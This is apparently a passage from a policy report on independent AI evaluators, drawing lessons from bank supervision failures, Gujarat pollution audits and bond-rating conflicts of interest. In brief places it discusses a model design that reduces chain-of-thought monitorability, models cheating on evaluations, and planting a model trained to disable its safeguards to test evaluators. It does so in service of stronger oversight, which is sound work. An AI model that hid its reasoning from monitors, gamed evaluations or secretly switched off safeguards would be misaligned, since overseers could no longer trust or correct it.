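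Until a law protects conversations with evaluators, employees have to rely mainly on their company's promises. Current and former staff of AI companies pointed out a related gap in a 2024 open letter, which said the companies had only weak obligations to share safety information with governments "and none with civil society". Some signed anonymously because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024).

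### Trade secrets and the right to speak

Companies have serious reasons to restrict these conversations. A new model design can be very valuable to a competitor, and journalists or outside researchers who learn of it may pass it on without meaning harm. The Free Press Journal reports that a person accused of bugging confidential meetings at OpenAI was arrested a few weeks before the dismissals. Secrecy can also serve safety, since a leaked design could make it easier to join a race to build models that people can't monitor. After The Information's article, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worried about starting such a race across the industry.

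But a model's design can also be evidence about its risk. Understanding AI explains that a conventional language model passes information through a series of layers before it writes each token. With recurrent depth, the technique introduced in Astra, the model sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it can do more work between tokens and its written reasoning may reveal less. OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra. Anthropic asks its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR because of the risk of leaks, and a similar rule at OpenAI would have ruled out discussion of one of the main concerns the three researchers had.

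A company can sometimes disclose the relevant property of a design without revealing how to build it. For example, Pachocki said publicly that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. An evaluator could ask for the exact figure, check it on the company's premises under a duty of confidentiality, and publish only whether his statement was true. Staff could then raise concerns about monitorability with the evaluator without describing the rest of the design.

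The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A useful policy would name the evaluators, list the few subjects that staff must not discuss with them, and state that staff may raise any other concern without a manager's permission. It could also provide an approved encrypted channel and have the evaluator keep the messages. If the company later suspected a leak, an independent person could read them, which would be impossible if they had disappeared. The policy could also include OpenAI's stated assurance that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

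Confidential interviews would help staff who don't want their employer to know that they have spoken. The evaluator could invite employees at random as well as accept volunteers, so that being interviewed would not mark anyone as a critic. It would also need to avoid very specific questions to the company, which can identify a source even if no names are published. If only two people know that a monitor failed in June, asking the company to confirm the failure would expose them both as possible sources. The evaluator could instead request all monitoring records from May to July and find the failure there. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that the 2024 inquiry into Altman's conduct gave OpenAI employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

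Companies could also let an independent reviewer examine the evidence before dismissing an employee who has spoken to an evaluator. The reviewer could check whether the employee broke a written rule and whether the company treats similar cases alike, without publishing personal details. A company would reasonably want to suspend a suspected leaker's access during the review, and some employees might approach an evaluator just to make themselves harder to dismiss. These problems seem manageable if the review is quick. Evaluators may need similar protection from their own employers. Carmen Segarra, a bank examiner, alleged that her employer dismissed her for refusing to change a finding.

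## Examiners who work inside banks

Segarra worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which assigned her to Goldman Sachs as a resident examiner, an official supervisor who works inside a single bank. Amodei cited such supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. They can spend years at one institution and read its confidential records, and they have legal powers that no AI evaluator has. They have still missed some very large problems and left others uncorrected.

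### How resident examination works

Two federal bodies supervise most of the largest American banks. The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the country's central bank and works partly through regional Reserve Banks such as the one in New York. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is a Treasury bureau that charters and supervises national banks. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the OCC had about 65 examiners and related staff on site at JPMorgan. They read the routine reports sent to the bank's managers and board. They also carried out about 60 examinations a year of particular parts of the business, each lasting three to six weeks.

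Federal law entitles the OCC's examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. The bank has no say over the scope of an examination. At JPMorgan, however, the OCC saw individual trading positions only if it specifically requested them.

After each examination the OCC sends the bank's senior managers a supervisory letter. A "Matter Requiring Attention" in the letter obliges the bank to respond promptly and fix the problem, while a recommendation only encourages it to. If a problem is serious or the bank fails to fix it, the OCC can issue a cease-and-desist order, impose fines or seek to remove officers. The Fed has similar powers. Formal orders are usually public, but supervisory letters and ratings are confidential, partly because news of a weakness could cause a bank run.

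The examiners are employees of the OCC or of a Reserve Bank. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and the Fed pays for supervision from its own income and from charges on the largest institutions. A bank can't withhold these payments in response to a supervisory letter it dislikes. Both agencies also rotate their lead examiners, typically after about five years, and for a year after senior examiners leave, the law bars them from taking a job at a bank they have supervised. Rotation limits friendships between examiners and bankers, but the agency loses some of what each examiner has learned about the bank.

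### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Staff interviewed for Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture in which people feared contradicting their superiors, watered down criticism to reach consensus, and deferred too much to the banks. One said they saw "capture", in which a regulator comes to serve those it regulates, set in within three weeks of starting the job.

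Interviews can't establish how often deference led an examiner to miss something. But the New York Fed had commissioned the report, and its staff had little to gain by describing their own workplace this way. Examiners also have a reason to stay on good terms with bankers. They may have a right to every record, but they need someone at the bank to explain what the records mean, and bankers explain more when the relationship is friendly.

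Beim recommended hiring people who would ask difficult questions. Segarra, a lawyer who had worked in compliance at several banks, joined the New York Fed in October 2011. One of her tasks was to examine how Goldman handled conflicts of interest, such as advising a company on its sale while owning a large stake in the buyer. By her account, Goldman could not produce a company-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance, and she concluded that it had no adequate one. She says her superiors pressed her to change this finding and that the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused.

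Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts. In them, Michael Silva, the New York Fed's senior official at Goldman, urges her to accept that the bank did have a policy. He also discusses a deal in which Goldman temporarily took over shares from the Spanish bank Santander, apparently to make Santander look better capitalised. Silva thought the deal was legal but shady, yet his team raised it with Goldman only gently.

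The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. Goldman said it had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. The disagreement was partly about what counts as a policy. Goldman had some written rules on conflicts, but Segarra thought they fell short of the guidance. A senior examiner can have good reasons to overrule a junior one on such a question, so the recordings are better evidence of the team's deferential manner than of whether her finding was right.

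Segarra sued in 2013 under a law that protects bank examiners who report possible violations of a law or regulation. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014 because the Fed's guidance on compliance was only advisory, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2015. No court decided whether Goldman's policy was adequate or why the New York Fed had fired her. A similar law would give little protection to an AI evaluator's employee who reported that a developer had broken a voluntary commitment.

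In November 2014 the Fed announced a review of whether dissenting views reached the officials who made decisions. An evaluating organisation could go further and let team members publish a dissent alongside its report. The public would then learn of a disagreement like Segarra's without anyone having to secretly record colleagues.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. From 2006, some of its traders in London also dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will fail to pay their debts. In 2011 the portfolio's net notional value (the face amount on which the contracts are based) rose from about $4 billion to $51 billion, and by the end of March 2012 it reached $157 billion. Other traders called the unknown buyer behind these huge trades the London Whale. The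 portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what the bank had told its examiners.

| Period | What the OCC learned from the bank | What the bank omitted or got wrong | What the OCC did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The office exceeded its stress limits eight times and made about $400 million on one bet | The portfolio had grown more than tenfold | Did not follow up |
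| January 2012 | The office exceeded its main risk limit, then adopted a new model that halved its measured risk | Said it planned to shrink the portfolio, then tripled it over the quarter | Asked no questions |
| February and March 2012 | The office exceeded more limits | Left key data out of standard reports and did not send a new management report on time | Did not notice what was missing |
| April 2012 | Limited data and general reassurances, after press reports about the trades | Did not disclose the growing losses until early May | Considered the matter closed by the end of the month |
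| May 2012 | Additional losses of more than $1.6 billion | Denied mispricing the portfolio, and sent a list of 60,000 positions in an unusable format | Began daily meetings and an intensive inquiry |

The bank had told its examiners almost nothing about the portfolio. Its reports to the OCC did not explicitly mention the portfolio until 27 January 2012, when the portfolio had already lost nearly $100 million. The bank also resisted requests for information. According to Dawn, Senate investigators said that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, at one point ordered the bank to stop sending the OCC daily reports of trading profits and losses. Although the OCC had a legal right to such records, a powerful bank could still make them hard to get.

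However, examiners could have seen that something was wrong without knowing about the portfolio. From January to April 2012, the office exceeded its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times. The bank promptly disclosed these breaches in its standard reports, but the subcommittee found no evidence that anyone at the OCC analysed the breaches or asked what trading had caused them. In April, the examiner who normally read one weekly report was on holiday, and his subordinates did not notice how large a loss it showed.

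Part of the explanation is how the OCC used its staff. The team responsible for trading had ten people under its lead examiner, and they spent most of their time on the investment bank, which held more assets. None of the staff who were responsible for the Chief Investment Office was an expert in derivatives until about April. The OCC had such experts in London but had not asked them to examine the traders there. Having 65 people at the bank was therefore much less useful than it sounds. An evaluator with six people at an AI developer could make the same mistake by concentrating on the model most customers use while a small research team runs a more dangerous one.

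The examiners were more effective once they compared evidence from different sources. The investment bank had valued some of the same contracts differently from the Chief Investment Office, and trading partners were disputing the office's prices by as much as $690 million. At a meeting on 9 May, the bank's chief risk officer denied that the office had mispriced its contracts. Soon afterwards, the bank began settling the disputes at the prices its partners demanded. One examiner wrote, "Does not add up." He was right, but the bank did not admit the mispricing until July, after reviewing recordings of its traders' phone calls.

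The most deferential officials worked outside the team at the bank. On 11 May Michael Brosnan, who ran the OCC's supervision of large banks, told its new head, Thomas Curry, that the losses were an embarrassment to the bank's leaders and not a safety issue. Curry asked, "Isn't it a little more than an embarrassment issue?" Brosnan replied that JPMorgan was good at managing financial risk. In her notes for a Senate briefing, the OCC's chief counsel accepted the bank's description of the trades as a hedge, a position that offsets other risks. In the same month, one examiner called the portfolio a "make believe voodoo magic 'composite hedge'" in an internal email. Daily contact with a bank can make examiners too friendly, but it also lets them see the evidence. Officials further from JPMorgan seem to have been at least as impressed by its reputation as the examiners inside it.

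The examiners' presence also helped the bank reassure investors. On 13 April its chief financial officer told them that the positions were "fully transparent to the regulators", although the OCC had received only a general description of them a few days before. Investors had no easy way to check because the examiners' findings were confidential. AI developers could use embedded evaluators in the same way, so an evaluator should be free to correct a misleading statement immediately.

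The OCC eventually issued six supervisory letters with 20 Matters Requiring Attention, lowered its rating of the bank's management, and issued a cease-and-desist order in January 2013. It also investigated its own mistakes and added expert staff at the bank. But its powers could not recover the losses, and they had not helped while nobody was asking why the bank kept exceeding its limits.

### Silicon Valley Bank

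The Fed's examiners understood Silicon Valley Bank much better than the OCC had understood the London portfolio. The bank, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

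The Fed's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (April 2023), led by Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. In late 2021 examiners issued six findings on how it managed the risk of losing its funding. They also noticed weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022. They were still planning to downgrade its rating on that risk when the bank collapsed.

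In August 2022 the Fed lowered its governance rating for the bank's parent company. It then spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, and the bank failed before the agreement was ready. The examiners had the necessary access and identified the main weaknesses, but they underestimated how serious these were.

Barr's review attributed some of the delay to a change in supervisory policy from about 2018. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Randal Quarles, who had led supervision for most of that period, rejected this explanation. The staff interviews support Barr's account, but they can't show how much sooner the Fed would have acted under the earlier policy. Waiting for more evidence can be sensible, because ordering changes based on a mistaken finding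 harms both the bank and the regulator's authority. But the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had been seeing the same weakness for over two years.

Depositors learned of the open findings only after the bank had failed. If the Fed had published them in 2022, the bank might have fixed the problems sooner, or depositors might have fled earlier. An AI developer doesn't have depositors who can make it fail in a day by withdrawing their money, so the case for keeping evaluators' findings secret is weaker.

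### Savings banks that lost their supervisors

Famous failures are a poor guide to whether supervision works in general, because losses that examiners prevent rarely make the news. Comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks is also misleading, because supervisors may watch the riskiest banks most closely, and a risky bank can sometimes choose a more lenient regulator. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, avoided these problems by studying a chance event in the 1980s.

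In the early 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly lent money for homes. In September 1983, the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas, mostly to be easier to reach. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Most of the remaining 11 were clerks or assistants, and only two were field supervisors. Those two were left with almost 500 savings banks between them, whereas supervisors later in the decade normally had no more than three each. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

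The rules for the savings banks did not change, so the researchers could study the effect of losing supervisors separately from the effect of regulation. They looked at savings banks with federal charters, which faced nearly identical rules across the country. Their measure of risk was the share of a bank's assets in commercial property, land development and certain subsidiaries, all of which were riskier than home loans. They then used a method known as difference-in-differences:

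effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

*A* is the average risky share in the district that lost its supervisors, *B* is the average elsewhere, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after the move. If the share rose from 8% to 14% in the affected district and from 7% to 8% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be five percentage points. This is the six-point rise in the affected district minus the one-point rise elsewhere, which presumably had other causes. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the move, and they had followed similar trends before it.

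The estimated effect averaged about five percentage points, or about 3.5 after adjusting for differences between banks and local economies. By the end of 1985 it had risen to more than seven points. That is a large effect, since the affected banks started with only about 7.5% of their assets in these investments. They also grew 15% to 21% faster than other savings banks.

Without accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses, these banks' capital, which absorbs losses, fell by about one percentage point as a share of assets relative to other savings banks. They used those items to report an increase of 0.2 to 0.4 points, so anyone who relied on their published accounts would have thought they were becoming safer.

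In early 1986 the other districts agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The extra risk-taking stopped growing when they arrived. They had not known the banks beforehand, which suggests outsiders can have an effect quickly if they have enough people and authority. There were 76% more enforcement actions than in the previous year, and staff referred more than 500 matters to prosecutors.

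Only one district lost its supervisors, so the study is a single experiment even though it includes many banks. Another event in the region, most obviously the fall in oil prices, could have produced the same pattern. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, since neither state depended much on oil, and again found more risk-taking where supervision had collapsed, in Arkansas. They found no effect among commercial banks in the affected district that were similar in size and business but had a different supervisor. In an earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) matched each of the district's 167 federally chartered savings banks with a similar one elsewhere and got much the same result. Together these tests make another explanation fairly unlikely.

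The effect on bank failures is less certain. The researchers calculated that the extra risk raised a savings bank's chance of failure by about five percentage points and led to roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. But an increase of five percentage points across 167 banks would mean only about eight additional failures. The 24 appear to include the district's state-chartered banks, whose lending the study did not measure. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), still concludes that less oversight made failures more likely and more expensive, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent banks.

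Other studies had similar results. In a 2016 paper that Kandrac and Schlusche discuss, Hirtle and colleagues found that banks that received more supervisory attention because they were among the largest in their region had fewer overdue loans. Rezende and Wu found in 2014 that banks examined more often had smaller loan losses.

The savings bank study is good evidence for oversight by people who can demand changes, but it is a much weaker precedent for AI evaluators who can only look and report. The system employed separate examiners and supervisors. Examiners checked financial records against the rules but could not judge the quality of a bank's loans or ask for corrections. Supervisors could do both, and could take their concerns to the bank's board. The move drove away nearly all the supervisors, while the examiners left more gradually, although the number of examinations also fell by 28%.

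### Powers that AI evaluators lack

More access would have helped most at JPMorgan, which concealed the portfolio's size and true losses. Even there, the OCC had received hundreds of warnings and failed to act on them. At Silicon Valley Bank, the main failure was slow action on problems examiners had already found. Deference is clearest in Beim's interviews, Segarra's recordings and the emails of senior OCC officials. It may also have caused some of the inaction, since an official who trusts a bank's managers has less reason to hurry.

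Bank examiners had stronger powers in all these cases than AI evaluators have today.

| | Bank examiners | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | Anthropic's permission | A four-month agreement covering four claims |
| Access to staff | Can question officers under oath | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects staff, and Apollo can suggest others |
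| Power to require changes | Binding orders and fines | None reported | None reported |
| Publication | Most findings confidential, formal orders usually public | No prior approval, limited redactions | Two reports, after redactions |

A bank can delay and complain, as JPMorgan did, but it can't legally refuse an examination, and deliberately misleading an examiner can be a crime. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders usually get non-public access to AI developers through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer that misled its evaluator would risk its reputation and perhaps a claim for breach of contract, but the evaluator could not compel it to produce any records it withheld.

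Deference is a greater danger for AI evaluators than for bank examiners because evaluators depend on the developer for access. The New York Fed's examiners were deferential even though Goldman could not send them away. METR needs Anthropic's continued goodwill to keep its access, and critics already worry about its personal ties to the company. Rotating individual evaluators would help with personal ties, but their organisation would still need to be invited back. A fixed term that the developer can't end early would address that dependence more directly.

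Some AI evaluators do have one advantage over bank examiners, because they can publish ordinary findings that examiners would have to keep confidential. Suppose METR found that a monitor at Anthropic missed a tenth of the company's internal use of its models. A bank examiner with a comparable finding could set a deadline for a repair and back it with an order. METR could only ask for the repair and tell the public about the gap. To make delays visible, it could regularly publish a list of its open findings, with the date of each and the developer's response, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If the Fed had published such a list for Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, it would have had to explain why the same weakness was still there.

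## Studies of auditors and raters paid by those they judge

A private auditor, unlike a bank examiner, usually depends on the company it reviews to give it its next contract, as Accenture does with Anthropic. Researchers have measured the effects of this dependence in other industries, most convincingly in a field experiment on factory pollution in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays a certified auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors have to renew their certificates every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for a false report.

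Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

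With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private auditor. They left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly assigned 233 to a reformed one, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept them.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
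3. Staff of independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning their auditors.

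| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance | 28.8% of readings | About 5.4% of readings |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Pollution about six months after the last audits | Baseline | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

In the usual system, 84.5% of auditors' readings were within the legal limits, compared with 55.7% of back-check readings. The difference of 28.8 percentage points is the rate of false compliance, which the reform reduced by 23.4 points, or 81%. For fine particles in smoke, auditors in the usual system reported most readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, which made plants look compliant but not remarkably clean.

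Part of this gap could have arisen even with honest auditors, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters properly that day. But auditors in the reformed system also arranged their visits in advance, and they reported far more violations. Cleaning up for the visit also would not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system, so the difference between the systems was not due to better auditors joining the reformed one. An auditor's record with one client is therefore weak evidence of how honestly it will report on another client that hires it on different terms.

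More accurate audits also led plants to cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) relative to plants in the usual system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The rise was small because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained above the limits. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

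The estimate of the fall in pollution is less secure than the finding about false reports. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual system, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. But they had evidence that those readings were genuine, including the plants' records of earlier violations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a bundle because they had too few plants to test each part separately, so the experiment can't show that changing who pays would by itself make auditors honest. The researchers think the parts depend on one another. An auditor paid from a pool can still take money on the side if nobody repeats the measurements, and back-checks have less effect if plants can look for a lenient auditor. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed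 system relative to the usual one. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so something else could have changed at the same time.

The pool's money was raised for the study, not collected through a levy on the plants. The experiment therefore did not test whether companies can influence a pool that depends on their contributions, as most proposed pools for AI evaluation would.

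### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Much of what AI evaluators produce is expert opinion about risk, which is more like a bond rating than a measurement such as a pollution reading. An agency that rates a bond judges how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard and Poor's charged investors until July 1974, when it began charging issuers too. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Standard and Poor's switch to study whether the source of the fee affects the rating.

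The study compared Moody's and Standard and Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until Standard and Poor's also began charging issuers, when Standard and Poor's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings. In a summary of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a whole category. This reduced the interest on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer around $51,000 a year in 1974.

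Standard and Poor's did not choose at random when to start charging issuers, so another change at the agency could have contributed. The study also compares ratings with other ratings, not with the bonds' true credit risk, so Standard and Poor's might have been too harsh before 1974 and then corrected itself. But the agency raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality. There is no obvious reason why a general correction would have favoured the bonds that brought in the highest fees.

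The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings, arguing that this model produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the potential conflict of interest. The think tank points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. This is evidence that the agencies ranked the securities in a sensible order, but they could still have inflated the ratings, because an agency that rated everything one category too high would produce the same order.

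Fees from issuers are only one source of bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors wanted these bonds but faced rules that made low-rated ones expensive to hold, so they too benefited from generous ratings. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than Standard and Poor's to important companies in which its own two largest shareholders had invested. An evaluator's donors could have a similar influence if they own shares in AI companies.

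A long relationship can also bias a rater. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer rating agency relationships had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. If the agencies had only gained better information over time, the higher ratings should have gone with fewer defaults. Embedded evaluation may carry the same risk, because it relies on a long stay to improve the evaluator's understanding.

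### When an honest report pays

An auditor with an unfavourable finding can report it and risk losing the client, or hide it and risk exposure. If money is the only consideration, the auditor will report truthfully when:

*p* × *L* > *q* × *V*

Here *p* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *L* is the penalty, including fines and lost business with other clients. *q* is the chance that an honest report loses the client, and *V* is the value of future fees from that client.

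In a hypothetical case, an auditor expects $2 million in future fees from a client and has a 40% chance of losing that client by reporting a bad finding. The expected cost of reporting it is $800,000. If a false report has a 5% chance of exposure and the penalty would be $5 million, its expected cost is only $250,000, so the auditor is better off financially hiding the finding.

| Situation | Expected cost of a false report | Expected cost of honesty | Which pays |
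|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $250,000 | $800,000 | False report |
| Future fees fall to $1 million | $250,000 | $400,000 | False report |
| Chance of exposure rises to 20% | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | Honesty |
| Client can't dismiss the auditor | $250,000 | $0 | Honesty |

Taking away the client's power to dismiss the auditor works here even if exposure remains unlikely, but halving the fees is not enough. The Gujarat reform changed most of these terms. Random assignment greatly reduced the chance of dismissal (*q*), back-checks raised the chance of exposure (*p*), and better pay gave auditors more to lose if the regulator caught them.

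The inequality leaves out auditors who never consciously decide to mislead anyone. Some psychologists argue that people deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even when they try. But the Gujarat firms changed their reports when their incentives changed, so reform can reduce at least some of this bias.

For an evaluator who takes no fees, *V* is the value of continued access to the developer. If a developer gets the kind of editorial control that Reuters reported Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking, outsiders see less of the evidence that could expose a lenient report, and *p* falls.

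### Back-checks on AI evaluators

Some findings about AI developers are as easy to check as a chimney's emissions. If one evaluator reports that 37 of 40 jobs reached the monitoring system, another can recount them. A second team can also rerun a test if the developer has kept the checkpoint and the instructions. An independent body could recheck a random fifth of such findings without warning. The Gujarat results are a good reason to expect that evaluators would be more careful if they knew their work might be rechecked.

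Judgements about a model's risk are much harder to recheck than pollution readings. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chimney ten days later, using a standard procedure, and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no equivalent for a question such as whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Anka Reuel told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored cheating, so two honest evaluators could have published very different figures.

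If nobody can show that a lenient judgement was wrong, the probability of a penalty, *p*, is close to zero, so even a large penalty has little effect. Paying evaluators for accuracy doesn't work either, because there is no accepted answer to compare their judgement with. Paying them to agree with a second team would encourage each team to say whatever it expected the other to say.

Even bond ratings are easier to check in the long run than evaluators' judgments of AI developers. Agencies rate thousands of bonds, and researchers can compare the ratings with later defaults. Evaluators assess only a few frontier models a year, and the catastrophes they worry about are expected to be rare. Several years without one would be likely whether the annual risk was one in 100 or one in a million.

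Evaluation bodies could use deliberately planted flaws as a partial substitute. Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical contract in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a developer could train a copy of a model to switch off its safeguards in certain conditions, and an independent body could slip it in among the models under evaluation. The body would know about the flaw, so it could tell whether the evaluators had found and reported it. This would test both their skill and their honesty, but only on the kinds of flaws that someone thought to plant. The developer would also have to keep the secret.

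Another option is to review how evaluators reached their conclusions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an oversight body examine some evaluations chosen at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that attract credible complaints. Evaluators would have to redo unsupported analysis at their own expense. A protected reserve would pay for other teams to replicate findings, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the work. Reviewers could use these methods to catch an evaluator who ignored inconvenient test results, but would find it harder to catch one who followed every step and then leaned towards optimism in the final judgement.

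Random assignment is also harder in AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, all trained to take the same measurements. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Each organisation has its own speciality, and a new evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Mählmann's findings are a reason to limit assignments, perhaps to two or three years.

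Better reports would not necessarily make developers safer, because voluntary evaluation has nothing like the Gujarat regulator's power to close a plant.

### Who could pay instead

A company can pay for an evaluator without choosing it. In Britain, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense. Removing the firm's choice is probably more important than removing the cost, because a company that can't pick its evaluator can't reward one for leniency with another contract.

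| Source of funds | Who would choose the evaluator | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer | The evaluator wants another contract |
| Voluntary pool | The fund | The fund wants companies to keep contributing |
| Compulsory pool | An administrator set up by law | Companies lobby over the fees and rules, and evaluators try to please the administrator |
| Public money | A government agency | The government may want the industry to grow |
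| Philanthropy | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | Donors may have interests in AI companies, and the developer can still refuse access |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund to which companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to select and pay the evaluators. The fund could start soon because it needs no new law, but a company could stop contributing if it disliked its evaluators' reports. Meta tried to avoid this problem with its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, by placing $130 million in an irrevocable trust. The board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

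Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make contributions compulsory. They cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies and can take legal action against companies that don't pay its fees. Under their plan, a committee would assign evaluators. Developers could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications but could not pick the replacement. Of the proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat reform because it combines assigned evaluators, pooled funding and repeat checks. It would need legislation and several institutions that don't yet exist.

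Public money would make evaluators financially independent of both developers and donors. A government agency could still hire private specialists, as *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests, though appointing them could cause delays, and they might get less access than officials. But governments have their own interests. President Trump has signalled he is unwilling to slow an industry that is driving the economy, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An agency whose budget depended on such a government might hesitate to publish a report that could delay a major model.

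Philanthropy, which pays for METR's work, is available now and leaves developers with no fee to withhold. Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale required. Insurers might also fund evaluations, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, policies usually cap payouts, so insurers would have less reason to fund careful work on catastrophes that would cost far more than the cap.

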